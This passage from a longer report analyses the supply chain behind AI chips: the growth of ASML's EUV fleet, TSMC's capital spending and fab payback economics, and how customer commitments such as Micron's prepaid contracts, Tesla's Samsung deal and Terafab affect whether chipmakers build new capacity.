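EUV machines went into mass production around 2020, and Patel expects chipmakers to still be using machines from that time in 2030. Each year's shipments therefore add to a large stock of older machines, so total capacity grows much more slowly than ASML's output.

The table starts with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and adds ASML's July plans. It assumes that output stays at 110 a year after 2028 and that chipmakers scrap nothing:

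| Year | Machines shipped | Total at end of year | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

ASML's yearly output rises by 69% between 2026 and 2028, but the total number of machines never grows by more than 26% in a year. Shipments have to keep increasing just for the total to grow at a steady rate. Faster machines add a few percentage points to these growth rates, which still remain far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips. The rest of that growth has to come from better chips and from EUV machines now used to make other products.

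Upgrading existing machines adds capacity faster than building new ones. If ASML made all 275 existing machines 5% faster, that would add as much capacity as about 14 new machines, or a fifth of its 2026 shipments. Upgrades also take no extra cleanroom space. ASML expects its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by more than 30% in 2026, partly because customers want the extra output.

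### How well can anyone forecast the supply?

Patel said ASML would make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was studying how to make 110 in 2028, and by October it wanted to make more than that.

ASML's own forecasts changed as much. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it didn't expect its 2026 sales to be lower than those of 2025, which came to €32.7 billion. A year later it expected 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, about 36% more than in 2025. (This covers all its products and services, so it doesn't mean 36% more EUV machines.)

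The near-term forecasts were much more accurate. Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027 were both within about five machines of ASML's July plans. ASML and Zeiss have to order parts and train workers long before a machine ships, so they can't easily change output much within a year. Over three or four years they can expand if they believe the demand will last. Patel thought they didn't believe it yet, and his ceiling depended on that as much as on the difficulty of making mirrors. ASML changed its plans when customers placed larger orders.

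That is a reason to distrust forecasts for 2030 that treat a supplier's current plan as a physical limit. But the mistake has a limited effect on AI chips. ASML's newer plans would bring the total at the end of 2030 to 755 machines, 8% more than Patel's figure of 700. If ASML somehow kept raising output by 30% a year after 2028, it would ship about 186 machines in 2030 and the total would reach about 864, or 23% above Patel's figure. Many of the extra machines would arrive too late to make chips in 2030.

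### Other machines

TSMC's equipment needs grew even faster than ASML's plans. *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (Tom's Hardware) reports a talk by Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive. In late 2025, TSMC estimated how many machines of all kinds it would need to buy over the next year. By the end of March 2026 it needed 1.5 times as many, and by July 1.9 times.

TSMC's planned capital expenditure for 2026 rose by only about 15% between January and July. TSMC may have added mostly cheaper machines, or it may not have to pay for many of them until 2027 or later. If many of the added machines are for later delivery, its suppliers have more time to respond than the near doubling suggests.

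A new fab also needs DUV machines, since they print about 50 of the 70 patterns on an N3 wafer. The best ones, immersion machines, project light through a film of water to get a sharper image. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. Demand for them was much weaker in 2025, so ASML started 2026 slowly and had to speed production up again. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028, as it does for EUV.

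When EUV machines are scarce, chipmakers can print some fine patterns with several DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure. But this takes more steps, costs more, and uses DUV machines that are also in demand.

Fabs also need machines that deposit materials, etch them away and measure the results. Tom's Hardware describes a general shortage of tools, but there is less evidence about how much the supply of these machines limits new fabs. According to Sterling and Vifflin, the analyst Marc Hesselink wrote in July that ASML's expansion was also good news for other equipment makers, because investors had seen ASML as a key bottleneck. If those investors were right, some other toolmakers could already supply more machines than chipmakers could use with the lithography machines ASML was producing.

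## When does new chipmaking capacity pay for itself, and why do suppliers hesitate to build it?

A chipmaker that can get enough machines still has to decide whether a new fab is worth building. It spends most of the money before it sells any wafers from the fab, so it has to predict demand several years ahead.

### How a fab earns its money back

A company earns nothing from a new fab while building it, and little while production ramps up, when the fab already has most of its staff and running costs. The fab brings in much more cash than it uses only after production has ramped up.

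Accountants spread the price of the machines over their expected life, usually about five years, and count about a fifth of it as a cost each year. This charge, called depreciation, stays the same whether the machines run or stand idle, so profit depends heavily on keeping the machines in use.

New nodes therefore earn poor margins at first. TSMC launched N3 in 2022, but said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that N3's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, would not reach the company average until 2026.

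A rough example shows how long a 3-nanometre (N3) fab takes to pay for itself. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that one making 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion, which is probably close to the cost in Taiwan. In December 2022, TSMC expected to spend about $40 billion on its first two Arizona fabs, which together would make roughly the same number of wafers.

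At $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI used for N3, a full fab would sell $12 billion of wafers a year. In 2025 TSMC turned about 60% of its revenue into cash, after running costs and tax. The example assumes that the fab does the same when it uses 95% of its capacity, and that half of its cash costs don't change with output. If it uses a share u of its capacity, its yearly cash in billions of dollars is

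12u − 2.4u − 2.28.

The first term is sales, the second is the costs that vary with output, and the third is the fixed costs.

Payback periods in the table start from the first spending and include two years of construction and one year of ramp-up. In the delay column, the fab is finished and staffed for a year before it sells anything.

| Capacity used | Cash per year after the ramp | Profit after $4 billion of depreciation | Payback | Payback with a one-year delay | Payback if the fab costs $40 billion |
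|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $6.8 billion | $2.8 billion | 5.6 years | 6.9 years | 8.5 years |
| 75% | $4.9 billion | $0.9 billion | 6.8 years | 8.3 years | 10.9 years |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | 10.9 years | 12.8 years | 18.8 years |

The fab loses money, after depreciation, if it uses less than about 65% of its capacity. Prices usually fall when demand does, which reduces profit further. At 75% of capacity and with prices 20% lower, a profit of $0.9 billion becomes a loss of about the same size.

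The last column probably makes Arizona look worse than it is, because it leaves out government support and any premium customers pay for American wafers. According to 张, TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its overall gross margin by only about two percentage points in 2026 and three to four in later years.

A fab that stays full is a very good investment. Over ten years of production at 95% of capacity, the $20 billion fab would bring in about $64 billion. At 50% it would bring in about $23 billion, which is a poor return for such a long wait.

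### Could the buyers pay for the fabs?

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that there was a "fab CapEx overhang", meaning that fabs cost very little compared with what people already pay for AI chips.

TSMC spent about $150 billion on buildings and machines in five years. Written off over five years, that comes to $30 billion a year. Patel and Dean estimated that NVIDIA used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, so its share was about $6 billion a year, and NVIDIA turned this into $200 billion of revenue. They concluded that NVIDIA could pay for entire new nodes.

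They made a similar argument about gas turbines, which power some data centres. The three largest makers expected to earn about $100 billion from turbines over five years and were investing about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid double to get turbines sooner, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Paying double would raise the cost of a data centre by only about 7%.

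The $6 billion makes the gap look bigger than it is, because it leaves out TSMC's running costs and profit as well as all the memory. But the gap is still huge with fuller figures. At Dylan Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, the fab in the example could supply about 11 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. Data centres of that size would cost about $545 billion, and the N3 wafers about $12 billion. Doubling the price of the wafers would add about 2% to the bill. (The same chips would need about three times as many DRAM wafers, so the memory fabs would cost more.)

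The companies with the most to gain from a new fab don't own it. TSMC said that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion. At its average gross margin, it made about $13 billion of gross profit on AI chips for all designers. Patel and Dean put NVIDIA's earnings that year at $100 billion. If AI demand collapsed, NVIDIA could stop ordering once its existing commitments ran out, but TSMC would still have the fabs and years of depreciation ahead.

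TSMC maintains this imbalance by holding its prices down. It told investors in January that its pricing would be "strategic, not opportunistic". Steady prices keep customers loyal, but they also leave TSMC with less to gain from an extra fab than its customers have.

TSMC isn't short of money either. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, about twice its planned capital expenditure for the year, so a loan from NVIDIA would make little difference. TSMC would be more likely to build a fab if a customer agreed to cover the loss if the fab ended up half empty.

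One customer may go further and own the building. C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Elon Musk's Terafab. The talks had not concluded, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such fab. If the talks succeed, Musk's companies could take on much of the risk that TSMC normally carries.

### What chipmakers remember

Chipmakers have built too much capacity before. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom. A glut of DRAM helped push Germany's Qimonda into insolvency in 2009, and Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012.

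The most recent crash was in 2023. Phone and computer makers had stocked up on memory during the pandemic, then cut their orders when sales weakened. Prices fell by more than half. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won that year and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion, a total of about $17 billion. In late 2022, SK Hynix had decided to cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Cuts like that are probably one reason memory makers had so little cleanroom space when AI demand took off.

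TSMC came through the same downturn much better. Its sales fell by about 9% in 2023, but its gross margin stayed above 50%. Few other companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas ordinary DRAM is much the same from one maker to another. So the memory industry's history explains the caution of SK Hynix and Samsung better than it explains TSMC's.

Suppliers outside the chip industry also remember building too much capacity. Patel and Dean describe how General Electric, Siemens and others built many more turbine factories in the early 2000s because they expected electricity demand to soar. Demand then collapsed, and the spare capacity nearly bankrupted some of them.

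Memory makers would have a reason not to expand even if they were sure demand would last. Consumers cut their memory purchases only a little when prices soared, so a small increase in supply could lower prices a lot. A new fab would then reduce what its owner earns from its existing fabs. Because there are only three large DRAM makers, any one that expanded would bear a large share of the industry's lost earnings. At its current profits, SK Hynix has a lot to lose from ending the shortage quickly.

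### Why waiting can be worth more than building

A company that builds a fab and then changes its mind can't get most of its money back. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why this can make it sensible to delay an investment that already looks profitable.

Suppose the $20 billion fab will run for ten years and its owner wants a return of 10% a year. The future cash from a fab running at 95% of capacity is then worth about $38 billion on the day it opens, and the cash from one running at 50% about $13 billion. If both outcomes are equally likely, building now is worth

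0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 13 − 20 = $5.5 billion.

But suppose the company could find out within a year whether AI demand will last. It could then wait, and build only if the news was good:

0.5 × (38 − 20) ÷ 1.1 = $8.2 billion.

Waiting is worth more because it avoids the bad outcome, even though it delays the good one by a year. Both calculations leave out construction time. With these numbers, building now makes money on average if the chance of lasting demand is above 28%, but it beats waiting only if that chance is above 81%. A company could therefore be fairly confident that AI demand will last and still be right not to build yet.

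The example overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because nobody is likely to learn in a single year whether demand will hold up until the 2030s. Competition also makes waiting less valuable. If a delay let a rival take a third of the fab's value in the good case, waiting would be worth only about $2.4 billion, and the company should build now. It should also build now if customers promised it $7 billion in the bad case, since building would then be worth $9 billion.

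### Why toolmakers see bigger swings than chipmakers

Changes in demand tend to grow as they pass up a supply chain. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this the bullwhip effect in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). One cause they identify is that customers exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage. During DRAM shortages in the 1980s, some computer makers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Their orders therefore overstated how much memory they would buy.

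Toolmakers would have a further problem even if chipmakers ordered only what they needed. Chipmakers buy most new machines to expand, so orders for machines depend on how fast chip output is growing. By the estimates in the previous section, there will be about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026. If chipmakers want 25% more in 2027, they have to buy 85. If they wanted only 10% more, they would buy 34, and ASML's orders would fall by 60% even though the number of machines in use would still be rising.

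That helps explain why ASML and Zeiss want firm orders before they expand. Slower growth in AI would be enough to leave them with too much capacity.

### Does TSMC's caution push the risk onto its customers?

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that TSMC was slowing AI down. TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the large cloud companies were sharply increasing theirs after the release of ChatGPT. Thompson attributed the shortage that followed to those two years of lower spending.

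Thompson thinks TSMC's caution is rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which don't shrink when sales do. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.

But if TSMC builds too little, the risk falls on the cloud companies, which lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. That loss is harder to see than an empty fab because it never appears in anyone's accounts, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

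Judging by the example fab, customers do have much more at stake. At the $10 million to $19 million per megawatt per year that data-centre builders charge for five-year contracts, 11 gigawatts would rent for $109 billion to $207 billion a year. Most of that would pay for the data centres. Still, the fab would lose $1.5 billion a year at half capacity, which is only about 1% of the rent.

Thompson sees no point in begging TSMC to build more, because that means asking it to accept a risk it has already turned down. He thinks only competition will work. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would invest more, and its rivals' new fabs would add to total capacity. But a chip designer needs years to move to another foundry's process and risks ending up with a worse chip.

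Thompson probably overstates how much TSMC's limited wafer capacity contributed to the early shortage, since packaging and memory ran short first. The low spending of 2023 and 2024 began to matter more in 2026, when N3 ran short.

The argument about competition looks stronger. When an analyst asked in July whether rivals' plans affected TSMC's own, Wei said TSMC always considers the competition. In October he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. 金融界's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank took this to mean TSMC would leave very little business for Samsung and Intel, and would raise its spending sharply in 2027 and 2028. It's hard to tell how much of that increase would be due to rivals, because demand has also been rising.

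TSMC says its caution lets it keep investing in bad years as well as good ones. It spent $167 billion on capital expenditure and $30 billion on research in the five years to 2025. In January it said that the same monthly capacity costs "substantially" more to build for N2 than for N3, and will cost more again for A14. It therefore plans capacity to keep its fabs well used on average, and aims for a gross margin of at least 56% over a whole business cycle.

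Wei also expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether there will be a dip before then. A temporary dip could do a lot of damage, because a new fab earns back its cost in its first several years.

TSMC has room to take more risk, however. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 66.4%. Even if none of its manufacturing costs fell with output, its sales could drop by almost a quarter before the margin fell to its target of 56%. A large fall in prices would reduce the margin faster, but TSMC could have some idle production lines and still meet the target.

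### How TSMC's spending has changed

TSMC's capital expenditure peaked in 2022, during the pandemic chip shortage, then dipped, and has risen quickly since 2024:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $30 billion | $57 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | about $36 billion | $76 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
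| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 35% |

张 reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's capital spending to reach $85 billion in 2027, UBS expects $90 billion, and the analysts Bloomberg surveyed expect $75 billion on average. Deutsche Bank expects $84 billion. TSMC says it is too early to give a figure, but that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

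TSMC is responding to AI demand. Its planned spending for 2026 is about twice what it spent in 2024, and its phone business has grown much more slowly than its AI business. When asked in July what was driving the increase, Wei said, "It's all AI related, everything." If TSMC would otherwise have kept spending about $30 billion a year, roughly half of the 2026 budget is a response to AI. This is a rough guess, since TSMC would have needed some extra money for N2 anyway.

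The response looks less bold when spending is measured as a share of revenue, as in the last column. TSMC spent about half of its revenue on new capacity in 2021 and 2022, but has spent only about a third since 2024. So far, it is investing more mainly because it is selling more. In 2026 it has raised its forecast for revenue growth from close to 30% to 44% and its spending plan by about 15%, which leaves that share almost unchanged.

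Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC kept its spending plan the same in October, when it made the last of those increases in its revenue forecast. TSMC may not have been hesitating, since it couldn't have spent much more with less than three months of the year left. It also acknowledged that machines were in tight supply, after saying in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion.

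Output won't grow as fast as spending, because machines cost more than they used to and each new node needs more of them. TSMC said in October that its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박, though most of the new capacity will now be for advanced chips. On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC had forecast growth of about 70% a year in N2 capacity from 2026 to 2028, and about 25% a year in N3 and N5 capacity from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the figures were now higher but gave no new ones.

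Supply is also slow to respond. Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that capacity would grow significantly in 2028 and 2029, about six years after the release of ChatGPT.

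## What kind of commitment makes a chipmaker build rather than ration?

A chipmaker can lose billions of dollars on a fab that ends up half empty. A buyer who wants the fab built can offer to bear some of that loss. Buyers' commitments range from a forecast, which costs the buyer nothing, to a fab of the buyer's own. But if the chipmaker has no room for more machines, even a very firm commitment may only move the buyer up the queue.

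### Who loses if demand falls

The table ranks seven signals by how much risk they usually take off the chipmaker, starting with the weakest:

| Signal | What the buyer promises | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | nothing | the chipmaker |
| Letter of intent | usually to negotiate, with no duty to buy | the chipmaker |
| Non-cancellable order | to pay for a fixed number of wafers or chips | the buyer for that order, the chipmaker for everything after it |
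| Minimum-purchase contract | to pay for a certain amount each year, needed or not | the buyer, until the contract ends or the buyer runs out of money |
| Money in advance | the same, with part of the cash already paid | the buyer, up to the amount paid, even if it goes bankrupt |
| Paying for the machines | the cost of some or all of the equipment | the buyer for the machines, the chipmaker for the building and staff |
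| Owning the fab | the whole cost | the buyer, for nearly everything |

How much a commitment protects a chipmaker depends on its size and length as well as its type. A small deposit on a one-year order offers much less protection than a five-year contract for most of a fab's output.

Length matters because the fab takes so long to build. The $20 billion N3 fab in the previous section would leave its owner about $7 billion short if it ran at half capacity for ten years. Suppose a customer signs a contract on the day construction starts, promising to pay for enough wafers to keep the fab 95% full, and the fab opens two years later. At the same 10% return as before, the contract would cover this much of the $7 billion:

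| Length of contract | Years left when the fab opens | Loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | nothing |
| 3 years | 1 | $2.0 billion |
| 4 years | 2 | $5.5 billion |
| 5 years | 3 | all of it, with $1.8 billion to spare |

The first year covers less than the others because the fab is still ramping up. If a fab takes 53 months to reach production, as in the slow American case, even a five-year contract would cover less than $1 billion. Ordinary wafer orders, even firm ones, end before a new fab opens.

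### NVIDIA ordered early and Google asked late

An early order can still win a buyer a large share of existing capacity. Patel thinks this is how NVIDIA got most of N3. He says NVIDIA told TSMC how many wafers it wanted well before Google or Amazon did, and signed orders it could not cancel or return. It may also have paid deposits. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, recalled SemiAnalysis estimating that NVIDIA would have more than 70% of N3 in 2027.

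Google and Amazon were slower, partly because some of their chips were delayed. TSMC also checked with circuit board and memory makers and found that NVIDIA had already secured the other parts it needed. That made NVIDIA's request more believable, since a customer without memory has little use for extra processors.

Google then raised its own request several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic with TPUs. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. When demand for Google's own AI products surged and it asked for more capacity, TSMC could offer only an extra 5% to 10% for 2026.

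This is Patel's reconstruction, and he admits he doesn't know exactly what happened. NVIDIA's disclosures about early orders and deposits support part of it, but he inferred the sequence of events at TSMC.

If Patel is right, NVIDIA's early orders mostly determined who got N3 wafers in 2026, because TSMC had no cleanroom space for more N3 machines that year. The orders may also have helped persuade TSMC to build the N3 fabs that open in 2027 and 2028. Patel also says Google has to put a lot of NVIDIA chips in its data centres because it can't get enough TPUs made. So some of the demand from Google that TSMC couldn't meet probably reached TSMC anyway through NVIDIA's orders.

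### Why a steady customer may beat a higher bidder

TSMC doesn't auction its wafers, so Google couldn't get more of them just by offering a higher price. Patel says TSMC prefers to serve the steadier customers who buy ordinary processors.

With a steady customer keeping it 95% full, the example fab brings in $6.8 billion of cash a year. An AI customer who paid 20% more would raise that to $9.1 billion, but if AI demand collapsed and left the fab half full at the normal price, it would bring in only $2.5 billion. The AI customer brings in more cash on average as long as demand collapses in fewer than about 35% of years.

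Presumably few people at TSMC think a crash is that likely, so average earnings don't explain the preference. The preference is more puzzling because, according to Patel, TSMC already earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips. A better explanation is that TSMC wants to keep its old customers for after the boom. Patel says Apple feels squeezed and has been talking to other manufacturers. If TSMC drove Apple away to serve AI companies and AI demand then fell, it would have to win Apple back.

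If TSMC doesn't charge more for scarce wafers, it has to choose between customers in some other way, and an obvious way is to favor those that have bought what they asked for in the past.

### Memory customers put money down

Memory makers have asked for much firmer commitments than they used to get. Micron, which has disclosed the most detail, had signed 16 agreements covering 2026 to 2030 by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take them, and have put up $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. These customers include four of the largest cloud companies and nine smaller car-industry suppliers.

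Micron told analysts that the agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion of revenue (S&P Global, 2026). The cash and letters of credit therefore secure about 22% of the minimum. Suppose a customer has agreed to buy memory for $100 and put down $22. If the market price falls below $78, the customer would save money by giving up its deposit and buying elsewhere, unless Micron took it to court. Memory prices fell by more than half in the 2023 crash, so a deposit of this size might not hold every customer to its contract.

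The pricing terms give customers less reason to walk away. According to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, the largest agreements generally have a minimum price and a maximum price, with the maximum set at the market level of the second quarter of 2026. If the market falls, the customer's price can fall with it, down to the minimum. In exchange for the guarantee, customers get protection from further price rises on existing products.

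It's less clear that these agreements made Micron build faster. S&P Global noted that Micron planned about $27 billion of capital expenditure for fiscal 2026, slightly less than analysts expected, although its plan for the next quarter was above their expectations. Micron may already have been building as fast as it could. If so, the deposits would affect its plans for 2028 and later, which the 2026 budget wouldn't show.

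SK Hynix had 14 long-term agreements by October, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. Some customers want to extend theirs (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). In July the company said customers' commitments would help it decide when to build and when to buy machines. It also said there was little risk of a glut because it was expanding to meet confirmed demand (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"*).

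That is too reassuring, because the agreements cover only a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity, and the company could fill them largely from existing fabs. The output most at risk in a downturn will come from new fabs near the end of the decade, and a five-year agreement signed in 2026 covers it only until 2031.

### Customers who offered to pay for machines

Some customers offered SK Hynix more than a deposit. The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026) cites six people who said customers had offered to invest in production lines reserved for those customers. Three of the six said customers had offered to finance equipment such as EUV machines. One proposal concerned the first phase of the large fab that SK Hynix is building in Yongin, south of Seoul.

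SK Hynix, which had plenty of cash, was wary of such deals. Two of the people said the deals could tie it to particular buyers and force it to charge them less. Another said that chipmakers don't want to commit to a company that ends up losing the AI race. They also worry that regulators might object if they favour some customers.

The money wouldn't have produced more memory soon anyway. One person involved said that available capacity was "essentially zero", whatever a customer offered. SK Hynix lacked finished cleanrooms, and paying for an EUV machine speeds its delivery only if the payment also secures a place in ASML's queue.

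SK Hynix instead turned to investors, planning to spend most of the proceeds of a Nasdaq share listing on EUV machines, according to 이 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 나스닥 상장처·심볼 확정…조달자금은 EUV에 집중 투입*. *KI-Boom wird fortgesetzt* (2026) reports that its EUV purchases come to 11.9 trillion won, or about $7.7 billion. At $300–400 million each, that would buy roughly 20 to 25 machines. If demand falls, SK Hynix's shareholders will bear the loss on those machines, but the company can sell the memory to anyone.

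Samsung has had similar offers. 김 (2026), in *머스크 "반도체 좀 팔아줘"…이재용 "그럼 뭘 해줄건데"*, relays a story that a fund manager at Capital Group told at a conference in June. Elon Musk offered Samsung a long-term contract for memory, and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, replied that everyone was offering that and asked what else Musk could do. Musk then offered to guarantee the financing of a new fab and got the same answer. The story has passed through several people, who may have embellished it.

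Still, it fits the other evidence. Once every customer offers a long contract and a guarantee, the offer no longer puts any one of them ahead, but together the offers give a memory maker good reason to build. According to 김, Citi analyst Peter Lee says that some customers now share the cost of new fabs and that others have to pay 25% to 30% in advance.

SK Hynix seems to be building sooner because of AI demand. In June it brought the timeline for its Yongin site forward by 12 years and warned that even this wouldn't be enough to meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). This is part of its plan to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three sites over several decades. Much of the extra output will come after 2030, and SK Hynix can still slow construction if orders weaken.

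### ASML prepares before the orders arrive

Commitments also help firms further up the supply chain. ASML's Christophe Fouquet said in July that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which gave them the confidence to add capacity, according to Benzinga. Morningstar reports that chipmakers began making down payments on their machine orders in the second quarter, and that the payments gave ASML the confidence to expand.

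But when an analyst asked whether ASML needed purchase orders before adding capacity, Roger Dassen said the company was already preparing for the possibility of making 110 machines in 2028 without having orders for that many. ASML can act on forecasts for now because the extra production fits in its existing buildings. A chipmaker that needs a $20 billion fab would want firmer promises.

The down payments protect ASML only on machines that customers have ordered. Morningstar also considered a case in which ASML's sales stop growing in 2029 and 2030 after the expansion. In that case, Morningstar's estimate of ASML's 2029 earnings per share falls from €77 to €57. That would hurt shareholders, but ASML would still be very profitable.

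### Tesla's contract and Samsung's Texas fab

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is the clearest case of one customer's contract bringing a factory into use. Samsung announced it in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. In July 2025, Nikkei reported that Samsung had delayed the project because it couldn't find customers. Later that month, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung through 2033.

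In April 2026, Samsung held a ceremony to mark the machines' arrival. It finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip in July, according to Nam's *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026). 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) reported that by September Samsung had started making trial wafers for AI5 ahead of schedule, because Tesla wanted the chips quickly and Samsung's lines in South Korea were full.

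In November, however, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* that trial runs across the fab might not start until mid-to-late December. Both reports can be right if Samsung ran a few early wafers on part of the equipment while still installing the rest. Samsung now plans to start operating the fab by the end of the year and reach full-scale production in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). 황 (2026) reported in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* that Musk expects AI5 to reach high volume around the middle of 2027.

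Tesla's contract wasn't big enough to pay for the Taylor fab, in which Samsung has invested more than $17 billion. If Samsung turned 60% of the contract's revenue into cash, as TSMC did with its revenue in 2025, it would get back about $10 billion by the end of 2033. At $20,000 a wafer, the contract would buy about 10,000 wafers a month for seven years. Samsung kept the detailed terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla has to pay for chips it doesn't take.

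The contract worked anyway because Samsung had already spent heavily on the building and only had to decide whether to buy the machines. The unfinished fab had no customers and was earning nothing. A well-known first customer also made it easier to attract others. EconoTimes reports that customers have now taken all of the fab's planned capacity.

Tesla's contract induced some of this capacity, but Samsung would probably have added part of it before long anyway. By mid-2026 Samsung's other advanced lines were full, so it had good reason to equip Taylor even without Tesla. If it would otherwise have waited until then to buy machines, the contract brought the fab's output forward by about a year. A second Taylor fab would be a better test, because Samsung hasn't built it yet. Samsung aims to start construction by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2030, when at most four years of Tesla's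 current contract would remain to support the fab.

### Intel and Terafab

In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next major process after 18A, if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees there would be no more blank cheques.

TSMC doesn't need this kind of promise from any one customer because many others could use the same lines. Intel had few outside customers and had already lost a lot of money on fabs it couldn't fill, so one customer's contract could determine whether it builds at all.

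Tesla has since become the first large customer for 14A, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), a short Hungarian report based on Tim Culpan's newsletter. That may be enough to keep 14A from being cancelled, but it doesn't yet show that Tesla has promised to buy enough chips to fill a new fab.

Terafab is the strongest commitment, since Musk's companies would own the factory. The governor of Texas says SpaceX plans to spend more than $16.8 billion on the first phase in Grimes County. Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* that Intel joined the project in April to help with chip design, manufacturing and packaging. Terafab has started ordering machines from ASML and three other toolmakers, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

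HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab has offered TSMC financing, a share in the business and fixed purchases. If the report is accurate, TSMC could add capacity while risking very little of its own money. But C.C. Wei has made it a condition that TSMC run the fab, whereas Musk said on 7 October that his companies would run Terafab and that TSMC might sublet part of it. TSMC has also sent teams to Texas to look at sites of its own, so it may expand there without Musk.

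Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Zhang. Much of Terafab is therefore still closer to a letter of intent, though the orders for machines make it more serious than a plan on paper.

Musk's companies are now customers or possible customers of Samsung's Texas fab, Intel's 14A, TSMC and Terafab. These projects all depend partly on the same sales of cars, robots and computing power. If those sales fall short, several fabs could lose the same customer at once, so it would be wrong to add up the announcements as if each had separate demand.

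Musk has also claimed credit for capacity that he probably didn't cause. He told investors in July that Samsung and TSMC were each investing tens of billions of dollars in Texas and Arizona to support Tesla's robots and robotaxis, according to 황. The claim is partly true of Samsung, but TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and is building there for many American customers.

### OpenAI's letters and the cryptocurrency miners

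In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data-centre project. The companies spoke of supplying up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, then estimated to be about 40% of the world's output.

The 900,000 wafers a month in the letters would be enough for about 64 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, using Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt. Sam Altman hopes to be adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, and even that would need only about 740,000 wafers a month. So the amount in the letters roughly matches OpenAI's largest ambitions, and no memory maker could safely have built fabs based on it.

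OpenAI also had trouble persuading suppliers that it could pay. Patel says that for about four months companies refused to sign deals with it because it didn't have the money, then changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. He was talking mainly about suppliers of computing power, but a memory maker would have had the same worry.

Both memory makers have expanded since then, but the letters probably explain little of that expansion. Every large cloud company was asking for memory in 2026, prices had multiplied, and SK Hynix bases its plans on agreements with 14 customers. OpenAI could be one of them, since SK Hynix has said only that they are major customers and include large cloud providers. The letters may have contributed more to construction indirectly, by alarming other buyers, who then hurried to sign contracts for their own memory.

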